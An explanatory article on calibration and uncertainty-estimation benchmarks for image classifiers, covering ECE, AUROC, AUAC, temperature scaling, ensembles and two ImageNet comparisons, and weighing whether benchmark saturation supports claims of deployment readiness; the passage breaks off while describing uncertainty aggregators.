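# Saturated uncertainty and calibration benchmarks in deep learning, and what they say about deployment

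## What uncertainty benchmarks measure and when one is saturated

Uncertainty quantification in deep learning studies how a neural network can estimate how likely each of its predictions is to be wrong. The estimate matters wherever a person or another system acts on the prediction. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when braking if its vision network cannot confidently establish whether the road is clear, and a medical diagnosis that a network makes with low confidence should go to a doctor. Neither arrangement works if the network assigns the same high confidence to its mistakes as to its correct answers.

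Researchers have proposed many methods for producing better uncertainty estimates, which they compare on benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases with agreed metrics. On some benchmarks, nearly every method now scores about the same. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reported this kind of saturating performance among nineteen methods and judged the top performers ready for deployment. How far that judgement can be trusted depends on what the scores measure and what it means for a benchmark to be saturated.

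### From a network's output to an uncertainty

Most of this research concerns classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of $K$ classes. For a given image the network computes one number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

These numbers form the probability vector. The class with the largest entry is the prediction, and that entry is the usual measure of confidence. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.67. The softmax function guarantees only that the entries are positive and sum to 1, so whether predictions made at 0.67 are correct 67% of the time has to be tested on data.

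The tests often use two sets of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and researchers usually keep 10,000 for testing. The 2012 edition of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 images for validation and testing.

Predictive uncertainty is a model's total uncertainty about whether its prediction is right. Researchers commonly divide it into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. For instance, a photograph may be so blurred that careful annotators disagree about it, and training on more photographs like it would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can in principle reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution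 that this division is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of model and the features it receives. For example, an object that is unrecognizable at 32 by 32 pixels may be obvious at a higher resolution. Someone deciding whether to accept a prediction should consider the total, since either kind of uncertainty can lead to a mistake.

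### How benchmarks score uncertainty

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Write $\hat Y$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence. A network is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p,$$

so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made at 0.8 are right. No finite test set can establish this exactly, because confidence varies continuously. The usual approximation is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator groups $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

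$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions fall into a bin with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the other 400 fall into a bin with an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. Because ECE uses absolute values, this figure doesn't show that the network is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. ECE also depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins, and estimating it from a finite sample introduces bias.

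Correctness AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures something else, namely whether uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. Let $u(x)$ be the uncertainty assigned to input $x$. Draw one correct and one wrong prediction at random; the score is the probability that the correct one has the lower uncertainty, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(u(x_{\text{right}})<u(x_{\text{wrong}})\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(u(x_{\text{right}})=u(x_{\text{wrong}})\big)$$

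An AUROC of 1 means that every mistake has a higher uncertainty than every correct prediction, while random uncertainties would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but could ruin calibration.

The order of the cases is what a user needs for selective prediction, in which the model declines its most uncertain cases and passes them to a person or a slower procedure. Coverage is the share of cases it still answers. The accuracy-coverage curve plots accuracy on the answered cases against coverage. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, give the example of an 18-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. It is right on about 95% of all test images, and on about 99.5% of the 80% it is most confident about. The area under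 this curve, the AUAC, condenses it into one number:

$$\text{AUAC}=\int_0^1 \text{acc}(c)\,dc,$$

where $\text{acc}(c)$ is the accuracy on the fraction $c$ of cases with the lowest uncertainty. At full coverage the curve always ends at the model's ordinary accuracy. A more accurate network can therefore obtain a higher AUAC even if its uncertainties are no better at picking out its mistakes.

The Brier score assesses the whole probability vector. It is the squared distance between that vector and the truth, averaged over the test cases:

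$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mathbf 1[y_i=k]-p_{ik}\big)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the true class of case $i$, and the indicator equals 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The logarithm of the probability given to the correct class has the same property, and its negative is cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) also divides the Brier sum by the number of classes. On ImageNet that makes the score a thousand times smaller, so Brier scores from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

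### Two models on which the scores disagree

Galil and colleagues constructed an example to show how far these scores can diverge. Two models predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
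|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brier score, three classes (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.54 |
| AUAC (higher is better) | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Correctness AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Largest coverage with accuracy above 95% | 0 | 0.40 |

All of model A's predictions fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so its ECE is 0. Model B's predictions fall in two bins. The first holds 40% of them, all correct with confidence 0.6, and the second holds the other 60%, all wrong with confidence 0.4. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.4 in both bins, so the weighted average, which is the ECE, is also 0.4. AUROC ranks model B higher because its correct predictions all have higher confidence than its wrong ones, whereas model A has the same confidence in every prediction.

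An investor who can choose when to trade should want model B. By acting only on its predictions at 0.6, the investor passes up 60% of the opportunities but never makes a losing trade. Every trade on model A's advice carries a 5% risk of loss, and the investor can't use the model's output to reduce it. Galil and colleagues add that the preference depends on the task. A weather service that must issue a forecast every day cannot abstain, so ECE or the Brier score is more useful to it.

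The two models also differ in whether their faults can be repaired afterwards. If the loss is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, model B's average loss is 0.16. A simple function fitted on held-out data, mapping 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0, would remove all of it. Model A's average loss is only 0.0475, but no such function can lower it, because the model's confidence already matches its accuracy. The part of a proper score's loss that remains after perfect calibration, because the model fails to separate right predictions from wrong ones, is called refinement error. It accounts for all of model A's loss and none of model B's. A network can therefore have an ECE near zero even if its confidence is useless for finding its mistakes.

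### Where the methods came from

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana showed that neural networks typically produced well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues examined the much larger networks of the following decade and found them overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. ECE rose when they made a network deeper or wider, and when they weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overfitting.

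The training curves in "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" suggest a mechanism for miscalibration, though the paper does not claim to have shown causes. Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, training keeps pushing it to be more confident, because that still lowers the cross-entropy loss. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test probabilities got worse.

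Their remedy was temperature scaling, the simplest common form of post-hoc calibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities with a function fitted on held-out data. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax step:

$$p_k(T)=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

With $T=2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.51 instead of 0.67. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. The user chooses the $T$ that minimizes cross-entropy on the held-out data. Tuning this one parameter reduced the calibration error of the CIFAR-100 ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that replaces $T$ with a full linear transformation of the logits, overfitted the small held-out set and left the CIFAR-100 network's calibration error at 25.5%, higher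 than with no correction.

Later networks have not all been overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found no general trend for recent or highly accurate image models to be worse calibrated than older or less accurate ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer models such as ConvNeXt were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. A large raw calibration error can therefore be easy to correct, and the ranking of models may change after correction.

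Deep ensembles appeared at about the same time as temperature scaling. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights and averaged their probability vectors. Giving each network its own random resample of the training data, a standard technique in older ensemble methods, made results worse. The different starting weights and a different order of examples already made the networks differ enough. At the time, most work on uncertainty in deep learning used Bayesian methods, which place a probability distribution over a network's weights and are usually harder to implement and slower to train. The ensembles matched or outperformed Monte Carlo dropout, a popular approximate Bayesian method. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute as a single network, both to train and to make predictions.

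Having several probability vectors for the same input makes it possible to calculate a division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of a vector, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, measures how spread out it is. For $M$ vectors $p^{(1)},\dots,p^{(M)}$ with average $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

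If two networks both output (0.5, 0.5), all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric under the formula. If one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average and its entropy are the same, but all of the uncertainty now counts as disagreement between the networks, and so as epistemic.

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout gets its several vectors from a single network. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at prediction time, passing the same image through the network many times, and using the variation among the outputs as the uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg write that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty on inputs far from the training data because all these passes stay close to one trained solution.

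The Laplace approximation also starts from a single trained network. It places a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on their trained values and wider in directions where the loss changes little. Users often apply it to the last layer alone. That requires no retraining and keeps the calculation manageable, but it ignores uncertainty in the features that reach the last layer.

Evidential networks need only one forward pass. They output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors, rather than a single probability vector. Larger parameters make the distribution more concentrated, and researchers interpret their sum as the amount of evidence behind the prediction. These networks are sensitive to the penalty term that controls this concentration during training.

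The Mahalanobis method works on the network's internal features. It calculates the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and then measures how far a new input's features $f(x)$ lie from the nearest class:

$$\min_c\,\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The method is meant to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data, for which the distance is large. It has no special way to detect a familiar kind of image whose content is ambiguous.

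Mucsányi and colleagues group uncertainty methods by their output. Distributional methods produce many probability vectors per input, or a distribution over such vectors. Examples are deep ensembles, MC dropout, the Laplace approximation and evidential networks. An aggregator, such as the entropy of the average vector, must turn this output into one uncertainty value. Deterministic methods, such as temperature scaling and the Mahalanobis distance, give a single value directly. Benchmarks usually build all the methods on the same backbone, the main network that turns an image into features. They compare the methods with a cross-entropy baseline, which is an ordinary single network with no added uncertainty method.

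### Saturation and stagnation

People often call a benchmark saturated when its top scores are close together, but the term has had no agreed technical meaning. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their performance is approaching the ceiling, the best score the benchmark allows in practice. If the top models are indistinguishable but there is no sign that they are near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Stagnation can come from a weakness that all current models share, noise in the evaluation, or test cases too coarse to show real differences. A new kind of model or a better test may end it.

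The distinction matters for deciding whether to deploy a model. Close scores near the ceiling of a valid benchmark can mean that the models have mastered the task, but on a noisy or insensitive benchmark they can hide real differences between models, such as the differences in robustness and calibration that Akhtar and colleagues mention.

Their index of saturation compares the gap between first and fifth place with the noise to be expected in that gap. For accuracies $s_1$ and $s_5$,

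$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}},\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}},\qquad S=\exp(-R^2)$$

The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Saturation counts as high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. $n_{\text{eff}}$ is an effective number of test items, which Akhtar and colleagues set by default to the square root of the actual number $n$. They do this because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the full $n$ would make the standard errors of the largest ones so small that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

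Of the 60 language-model benchmarks assessed with the index, 29 showed high or very high saturation. All 60 are text-only, and benchmarks that include images were deliberately excluded. Applying the index to image classifiers, or to scores such as ECE and AUROC, would therefore extend it beyond the cases on which it was tested.

The saturation index depends heavily on the sample size used to estimate noise. Suppose five image classifiers are tested on 50,000 images, and the best has an accuracy of 0.80 and the fifth 0.79. The default effective size is about 224, which gives a standard error of 0.038, an $R$ of 0.26 and an index of about 0.93, or very high saturation. Using all 50,000 images reduces the standard error to 0.0026 and raises $R$ to 3.9, so the index falls to about 0.0000002, in the lowest category. Under the default, this benchmark would show high saturation whenever the top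 five models were within about 2.3 percentage points of one another, compared with about 0.15 points using the full count.

The example is typical. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root with the full $n$, only 18.3% of their benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from least to most saturated changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better suited to comparing benchmarks than to deciding whether a particular one is saturated. Even with the full $n$, the formula probably overstates the noise when two classifiers are tested on the same images, because it adds their variances as though the images were different. The classifiers tend to fail on many of the same images, and these shared failures cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other.

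The index also uses the best score so far in place of the best possible score, so it does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. Five models with accuracies between 0.20 and 0.21 would receive the same 0.93 as the five between 0.79 and 0.80, because $s(1-s)$ has the same value at 0.20 as at 0.80. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that tight clustering at low scores does not show that models have solved the task.

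The standard error above applies to averages over individual test items, so it doesn't carry over to AUROC, which depends on pairs of predictions, or ECE, which depends on absolute gaps between binned averages. Each needs its own noise estimate, for example from recalculating the score on many random resamples of the test set. Comparing methods instead of finished networks adds another source of variation, because the same method produces a different network when started from a different random seed.

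The best attainable scores are even harder to determine. ECE cannot go below 0 and AUROC cannot exceed 1, but no method can predict every mistake on ambiguous images, so the best attainable AUROC may be well below 1. The same ambiguity keeps the best attainable Brier score above 0. The maximum AUAC depends on the network's accuracy and is below 1 for any network that makes mistakes.

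## The comparison of nineteen methods that reported saturation

Mucsányi and colleagues designed their benchmark, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, mainly to find out whether any existing method gives separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They concluded that none does. They found saturation when they ran further tests of the same methods, measuring predictive uncertainty through correctness AUROC, AUAC and ECE.

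### Methods and training

The nineteen methods, including the cross-entropy baseline, consist of twelve distributional and seven deterministic methods. Several closely resemble the methods introduced above. A shallow ensemble puts several output layers on one shared backbone, which takes much less computation than training several networks. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) saves copies of the weights late in training, fits a Gaussian distribution to them and draws 30 networks from it. Of the two evidential methods, EDL (evidential deep learning) calculates its Dirichlet parameters from the logits, while PostNet (posterior network) calculates them from how densely the training images of each class surround the new image in the network's feature space. Like the Mahalanobis method, DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) also measures density in feature space, but it constrains the network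 during training so that distances between features reflect distances between images.

Other methods add or replace parts of the network. Loss prediction and correctness prediction train an extra output to estimate the network's loss or its chance of being right. HET and HET-XL predict a Gaussian distribution over the logits, or over the features just before them, whose spread depends on the image. HetClassNN combines an image-dependent spread with MC dropout. Two methods use an approximate Gaussian process, a probabilistic model over functions, as the last layer. DUQ measures an image's distance from a learned centre for each class. It had memory and stability problems on ImageNet, so the ImageNet results cover the other eighteen methods.

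All eighteen started from published weights for a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, already trained on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues trained it for 50 more epochs, or passes through the training set. The baseline reached an accuracy of 0.785. For each method, they searched for the learning rate and weight decay that gave the best correctness AUROC on validation images. They then ran those settings with five random seeds and reported the mean, lowest and highest scores. The experiments took 1.5 years of computing time on a single graphics processor (GPU).

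This design removed two common causes of misleading comparisons, different backbones and careful tuning of only the newest method. It also favored the distributional methods, because each could use whichever of up to fourteen aggregators worked best on a task. The baseline had no such choice, which makes its strong results more convincing.

### Predictive uncertainty

Most methods had a correctness AUROC within 0.014 of the baseline's. A gain of 0.014 means that, among 1,000 random pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, the method ranks 14 more pairs correctly than the baseline. HET-XL, from 2023, did no better than deep ensembles or MC dropout, which are several years older.

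These scores are close but not necessarily tied. Suppose a network misclassifies 21.5% of 50,000 test images and has an AUROC of 0.85. By a standard approximation, the sampling error of that score is about 0.002, and the error in the difference between two methods is usually smaller when both are tested on the same images. Two methods at opposite ends of the band, 0.028 apart, would differ by much more than the choice of test images could explain. Random seeds add further variation, but a narrow band alone does not make the methods statistically indistinguishable, which the definition of saturation requires.

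EDL and PostNet were clear exceptions, with considerably higher AUROCs than the rest. But they also had lower classification accuracy, and their AUROC advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy from all methods.

A network can become less accurate and still obtain a better correctness AUROC. Suppose it classifies 80 of 100 images correctly with no uncertainty, and assigns the same higher uncertainty to the other 20, of which it gets half right. Its accuracy is 90% and its AUROC is 0.94. If it instead got all 20 wrong, its accuracy would fall to 80%, but its AUROC would rise to 1, because every mistake would have a higher uncertainty than every correct prediction. The AUROC improves only because the network gets more of the uncertain images wrong, and tuning on correctness AUROC alone does nothing to discourage this.

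AUAC penalizes the lost accuracy. In the example, the two networks have the same accuracy up to 80% coverage, and the second is less accurate beyond that. EDL and PostNet therefore lost their lead on ImageNet under AUAC. Every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91, most fell within a range of 0.03, and only a few beat the baseline. Mahalanobis scored low because its uncertainty module learns to recognize corrupted images and provides little information about which ordinary images the network will misclassify.

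Accuracy accounts for much of an AUAC above 0.91. A network with the baseline's accuracy of 0.785 would have an AUAC of 0.785 if it declined images at random, and about 0.975 if it declined every wrong prediction before any right one. A score of 0.91 is therefore about two-thirds of the way from random to perfect ordering.

A small difference in AUAC can also mean a large relative difference in mistakes. Subtracting AUAC from 1 gives the average error rate on answered cases. If the band ran from 0.91 to 0.94, that rate would range from 9% to 6%, and the best method would make a third fewer mistakes than the worst.

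The ECE results varied much more. The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling only matched the baseline on AUROC but had much lower calibration errors. Both use held-out validation data, which the Laplace approximation needs to set how widely the weights may vary. Of the other methods, only DDU and Mahalanobis used validation data to fit their uncertainty modules, and Mahalanobis used it to learn to detect corrupted images. The ECE comparison therefore partly measures the benefit of extra data, and it doesn't show that a deep ensemble would still be worse calibrated if it received the same correction.

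Mucsányi and colleagues also scored each method's estimated probability of being right with the logarithmic scoring rule, which depends on both calibration and refinement error. On average, most methods beat the baseline on this score, and EDL did best. So the claim that few methods improve on an ordinary network is well supported for AUAC but doesn't hold for every measure of predictive uncertainty.

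### Tasks that remained difficult

Mucsányi and colleagues tested estimates of aleatoric uncertainty by comparing them with human disagreement. They used ImageNet-ReaL, which provides new labels from several annotators for each ImageNet validation image. They measured disagreement about an image by the entropy of its labels, which is zero when all annotators agree. The rank correlation between a method's uncertainties and this entropy was between 0.37 and 0.46 for every method except Mahalanobis, which showed no correlation.

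The best possible correlation is below 1 because many images tie at zero entropy, but nobody knows how far below. Mucsányi and colleagues inferred that there is ample room for improvement because some methods were consistently better than others. Their inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Similar scores with an unknown maximum also fit the definition of stagnation, and noise in the annotators' votes could contribute to stagnation.

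The methods differed more clearly in how well they detected corrupted images. Half of the test images were ordinary photographs, and half had artificial corruptions at the second of five severity levels, which reduced accuracy by 27%. Here AUROC measured how often a corrupted image received a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one. DDU scored lowest, at 0.675, although its feature-density measure is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs.

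Mahalanobis performed best, but it was the only method trained to detect these corruptions at this severity. Deep and shallow ensembles outperformed it at the third level, and it fell below the baseline at the fourth and fifth. Its lead therefore depended on knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar image to expect, which deployers often don't know.

The methods failed most clearly at separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If the entropy formula in the previous section worked as intended, an ambiguous photograph of a familiar object would have high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. However, for all twelve distributional methods, the two estimates had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 across ImageNet images. Users can learn little from such strongly correlated estimates about whether more training data would help.

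Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable on ImageNet because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data than clear ones, so the network has less opportunity to learn about them. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the methods' aleatoric estimates with the entropy of the human labels, which had a correlation of at most 0.45 with the epistemic estimates from a related formula. Most of the correlation above that level must therefore come from the estimates themselves. The aleatoric part also detected corrupted images better than the epistemic part in almost every case, although the epistemic part is supposed to be better at this.

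Taking the two estimates from different methods was more promising. The baseline's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis score had a rank correlation of only 0.15. This pair still has the Mahalanobis score's weakness on corruptions it was not trained to detect.

These failures don't directly weaken the results on predictive uncertainty, which concern only the total uncertainty. They matter when the response depends on the cause of the uncertainty, for example when an operator must choose between taking a new photograph and retraining the network.

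### What each method costs

The methods differed far more in computing time than in AUAC. The table gives the average time to process one batch of ImageNet images.

| Method | Seconds per batch | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy baseline | 0.061 | 1 |
| Shallow ensemble | 0.065 | 1.1 |
| EDL | 0.076 | 1.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.077 | 1.3 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.39 | 6.4 |
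| Deep ensemble of five networks | 0.48 | 7.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.54 | 25 |
| MC dropout | 2.12 | 35 |
| DDU | 2.39 | 39 |
| SWAG | 2.87 | 47 |

Small differences in these timings mean little. Temperature scaling only adds a division to the baseline's work, yet its times ranged from 0.067 to 0.104 seconds. HET took 0.049 seconds, less than the baseline, although it does more calculation. The large differences have clearer causes, such as the repeated predictions that MC dropout and SWAG make for each image. These differences also depend on the implementation, and a more efficient one could reduce them.

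When two methods score nearly the same, the one that needs less computation is the sensible default. MC dropout took 35 times as long as the baseline, and its AUROC fell within the same narrow range. The extra time could rule it out for a system that must respond quickly, and would greatly increase the cost of running a system that processes millions of images. To justify using it, a deployer would need evidence that it does better on a task that matters to them, such as recognizing unfamiliar images.

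These results favour the ordinary network for deployers who only need to rank predictions by uncertainty. If the probabilities themselves must be accurate, temperature scaling can be added with little extra computation, provided suitable held-out data are available. An ensemble may still be worthwhile if mistakes have serious consequences, because even a small reduction in the error rate can then justify several times the computing time.

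### The claim about deployment

Mucsányi and colleagues wrote that benchmarks of calibration and predictive uncertainty are "starting to become saturated" and that, according to their experiments, the top performers are "ready for deployment". They went further on selective prediction, calling that task saturated.

In experiments on ImageNet with one backbone, most of the eighteen methods ranked predictions about as well as an ordinary network does, and some had much lower calibration error. The similar rankings are good evidence that changing the uncertainty method will do little to improve selective prediction for a similar network on similar images.

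Inferring saturation from close scores requires evidence that the best methods are near the ceiling, which agreement among methods that share a backbone cannot provide. The AUAC calculation above shows a considerable gap between 0.91 and perfect ordering, although ambiguous images may make part of it impossible to close. Until someone establishes how large that part is, the AUAC results could equally well be described as stagnation. For ECE, the large gains from the Laplace approximation and temperature scaling show that calibration can be improved, but not that the methods have converged.

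Whether a method is ready for deployment depends on what the application can tolerate. A photo-sorting service might accept a 9% error rate on the images it answers, while a hospital might not accept 1%. The benchmark set no such requirement and did not test the methods in use, so its ranking alone does not show which methods are ready. Even the best available method can be inadequate for a particular job, and a mid-ranked one can be good enough for an easier job.

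Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits, noting that they had tested only two datasets, both for classification, and only models that had finished training on large amounts of data. Although they were optimistic about deployment, they advised researchers to define the task precisely and to try methods in the final deployment domain before making basic design choices.

### A second benchmark on ImageNet

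In November 2026 a second group published a selective-prediction benchmark that also used ImageNet and a ResNet-50. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) introduced a software package for adding uncertainty estimates to existing models and used it to compare 23 methods with a single-model baseline. Some of the methods produce credal sets, which are sets of plausible probability vectors with no weights to indicate which are more likely.

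The score for selective prediction is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. Rejection is 1 minus coverage, so this curve is the accuracy-coverage curve read from right to left, and its area equals the AUAC. The table also gives the AUROC for detecting images very different from ImageNet's, averaged over two datasets, one of textures and one of photographs of plants and animals.

| Method | AUAC | AUROC for unfamiliar images |
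|---|---:|---:|
| Deep ensemble of ten networks | 0.935 | 0.820 |
| Credal Bayesian network | 0.934 | 0.823 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.930 | 0.778 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.798 |
| Single-model baseline | 0.927 | 0.779 |
| MC dropout | 0.921 | 0.780 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.821 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.803 |
| EDL | 0.907 | 0.743 |
| PostNet | 0.879 | 0.564 |
| Efficient credal prediction | 0.860 | 0.678 |

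To three decimal places, six of the 23 methods beat the baseline on AUAC, two tied with it and fifteen did worse. Hofman and colleagues called the baseline "highly competitive" and found that the evidential methods consistently did worse. How a method compared with others depended heavily on the task. The Laplace approximation, for example, was worse than the baseline at selective prediction but among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar images.

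In both benchmarks, an ordinary network is hard to beat at selective prediction, and methods differ more clearly at detecting unfamiliar images. The results for the evidential methods are also consistent once the metrics are taken into account. EDL and PostNet led the 2024 comparison on correctness AUROC but not on AUAC, which, unlike correctness AUROC, penalizes lost accuracy. Their AUAC was poor in the 2026 benchmark.

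AUAC scores are more spread out in the 2026 benchmark than in the 2024 study. In the 2024 study, most methods were within 0.03 of one another and all but Mahalanobis exceeded 0.91. In the 2026 benchmark, the scores range from 0.860 to 0.935, and both evidential methods are below 0.91. The choice of metric can't explain the difference, since both used AUAC. Random variation between runs is also an unlikely explanation, since the standard deviations over three seeds were about 0.001 or less.

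Differences in training and tuning are more likely causes. Hofman and colleagues started from different published weights and trained for 20 epochs instead of 50. They generally took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues searched for good settings on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the original strength of EDL's penalty term prevented learning with 1,000 classes, so they reduced it to 0.001, while Hofman and colleagues used 0.01. Neither study isolated the effect of this choice, so it is only one possible reason for the lower score.

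The formula used to calculate uncertainty also affected the results. Hofman and colleagues used the measure proposed with each method, while the 2024 study chose the best aggregator for the task. When Hofman and colleagues replaced entropy with 1 minus the highest average probability, the Laplace approximation's AUAC rose from 0.916 to 0.922. This closed about half of its gap to the baseline without changing the network.

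The deep ensemble's advantage over the baseline was small but consistent. Its AUAC was 0.008 higher, which reduces the average error rate on answered cases from 7.3% to 6.5%, or by about 11%. On ImageNet, ensemble-based models took about 25 hours to train, compared with about three hours for single models. An ensemble of ten also runs ten networks for every prediction. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be, which neither benchmark takes into account.

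Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles to users who need good performance on several tasks, and DDU to those who also need efficiency, because DDU trains only one network. In the 2024 study, however, DDU took 39 times as long as the baseline to process a batch, and about five times as long as an ensemble of five, so its efficiency in that implementation was limited to training. In the 2026 benchmark, its AUROC for detecting images that closely resemble ImageNet's classes without belonging to them was only 0.681, compared with 0.777 for the baseline. A deployer who expects such inputs could do better with the baseline.

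## How the formula for the uncertainty score changes the comparison

Mucsányi et al. and Hofman, Damke et al. chose their aggregators differently. This choice can change how a deep ensemble or MC dropout ranks, because its benchmark score depends on the aggregation formula as well as the method.

A distributional method needs a formula for the uncertainty score because its raw output can't be used directly to sort cases. For one ImageNet photograph, an ensemble of five networks outputs five vectors of 1,000 probabilities each. A rule such as "send the most uncertain 10% to a person" needs one number per photograph, which the formula, or aggregator, computes. In the 2024 study, the predicted class was always the most probable class of the average vector, regardless of the aggregator. Two aggregators applied to the same networks therefore have the same accuracy, and their correctness AUROC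 or AUAC can differ only because they order the cases differently. Gillis and Trappenberg treat how to compute this number as a research question largely independent of the method that produced the probabilities.

### The formulas

Most of the aggregators in the 2024 study start from one of two averages of the $M$ probability vectors. One is the ordinary average $\bar p$. The other averages the logarithms of the probabilities and applies the softmax function to the result:

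$$\tilde p=\text{softmax}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p^{(m)}\Big)$$

The geometric mean of the ensemble members' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, gives a class a low probability if even one member gives it a probability near zero. For two members that output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5), the ordinary average is about (0.75, 0.25) and the rescaled geometric mean is about (0.91, 0.09).

Three aggregators use entropy:

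$$H(\bar p),\qquad H(\tilde p),\qquad \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

Researchers usually take the first two as measures of total uncertainty and the third, the mean entropy of the members, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Three more follow the same pattern with the highest probability in place of entropy:

$$1-\max_k \bar p_k,\qquad 1-\max_k \tilde p_k,\qquad 1-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p^{(m)}_k$$

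Four aggregators measure disagreement among the members, which researchers usually associate with epistemic uncertainty. The best known is mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy formula introduced earlier. The expected divergence measures how far the members lie from the geometric average:

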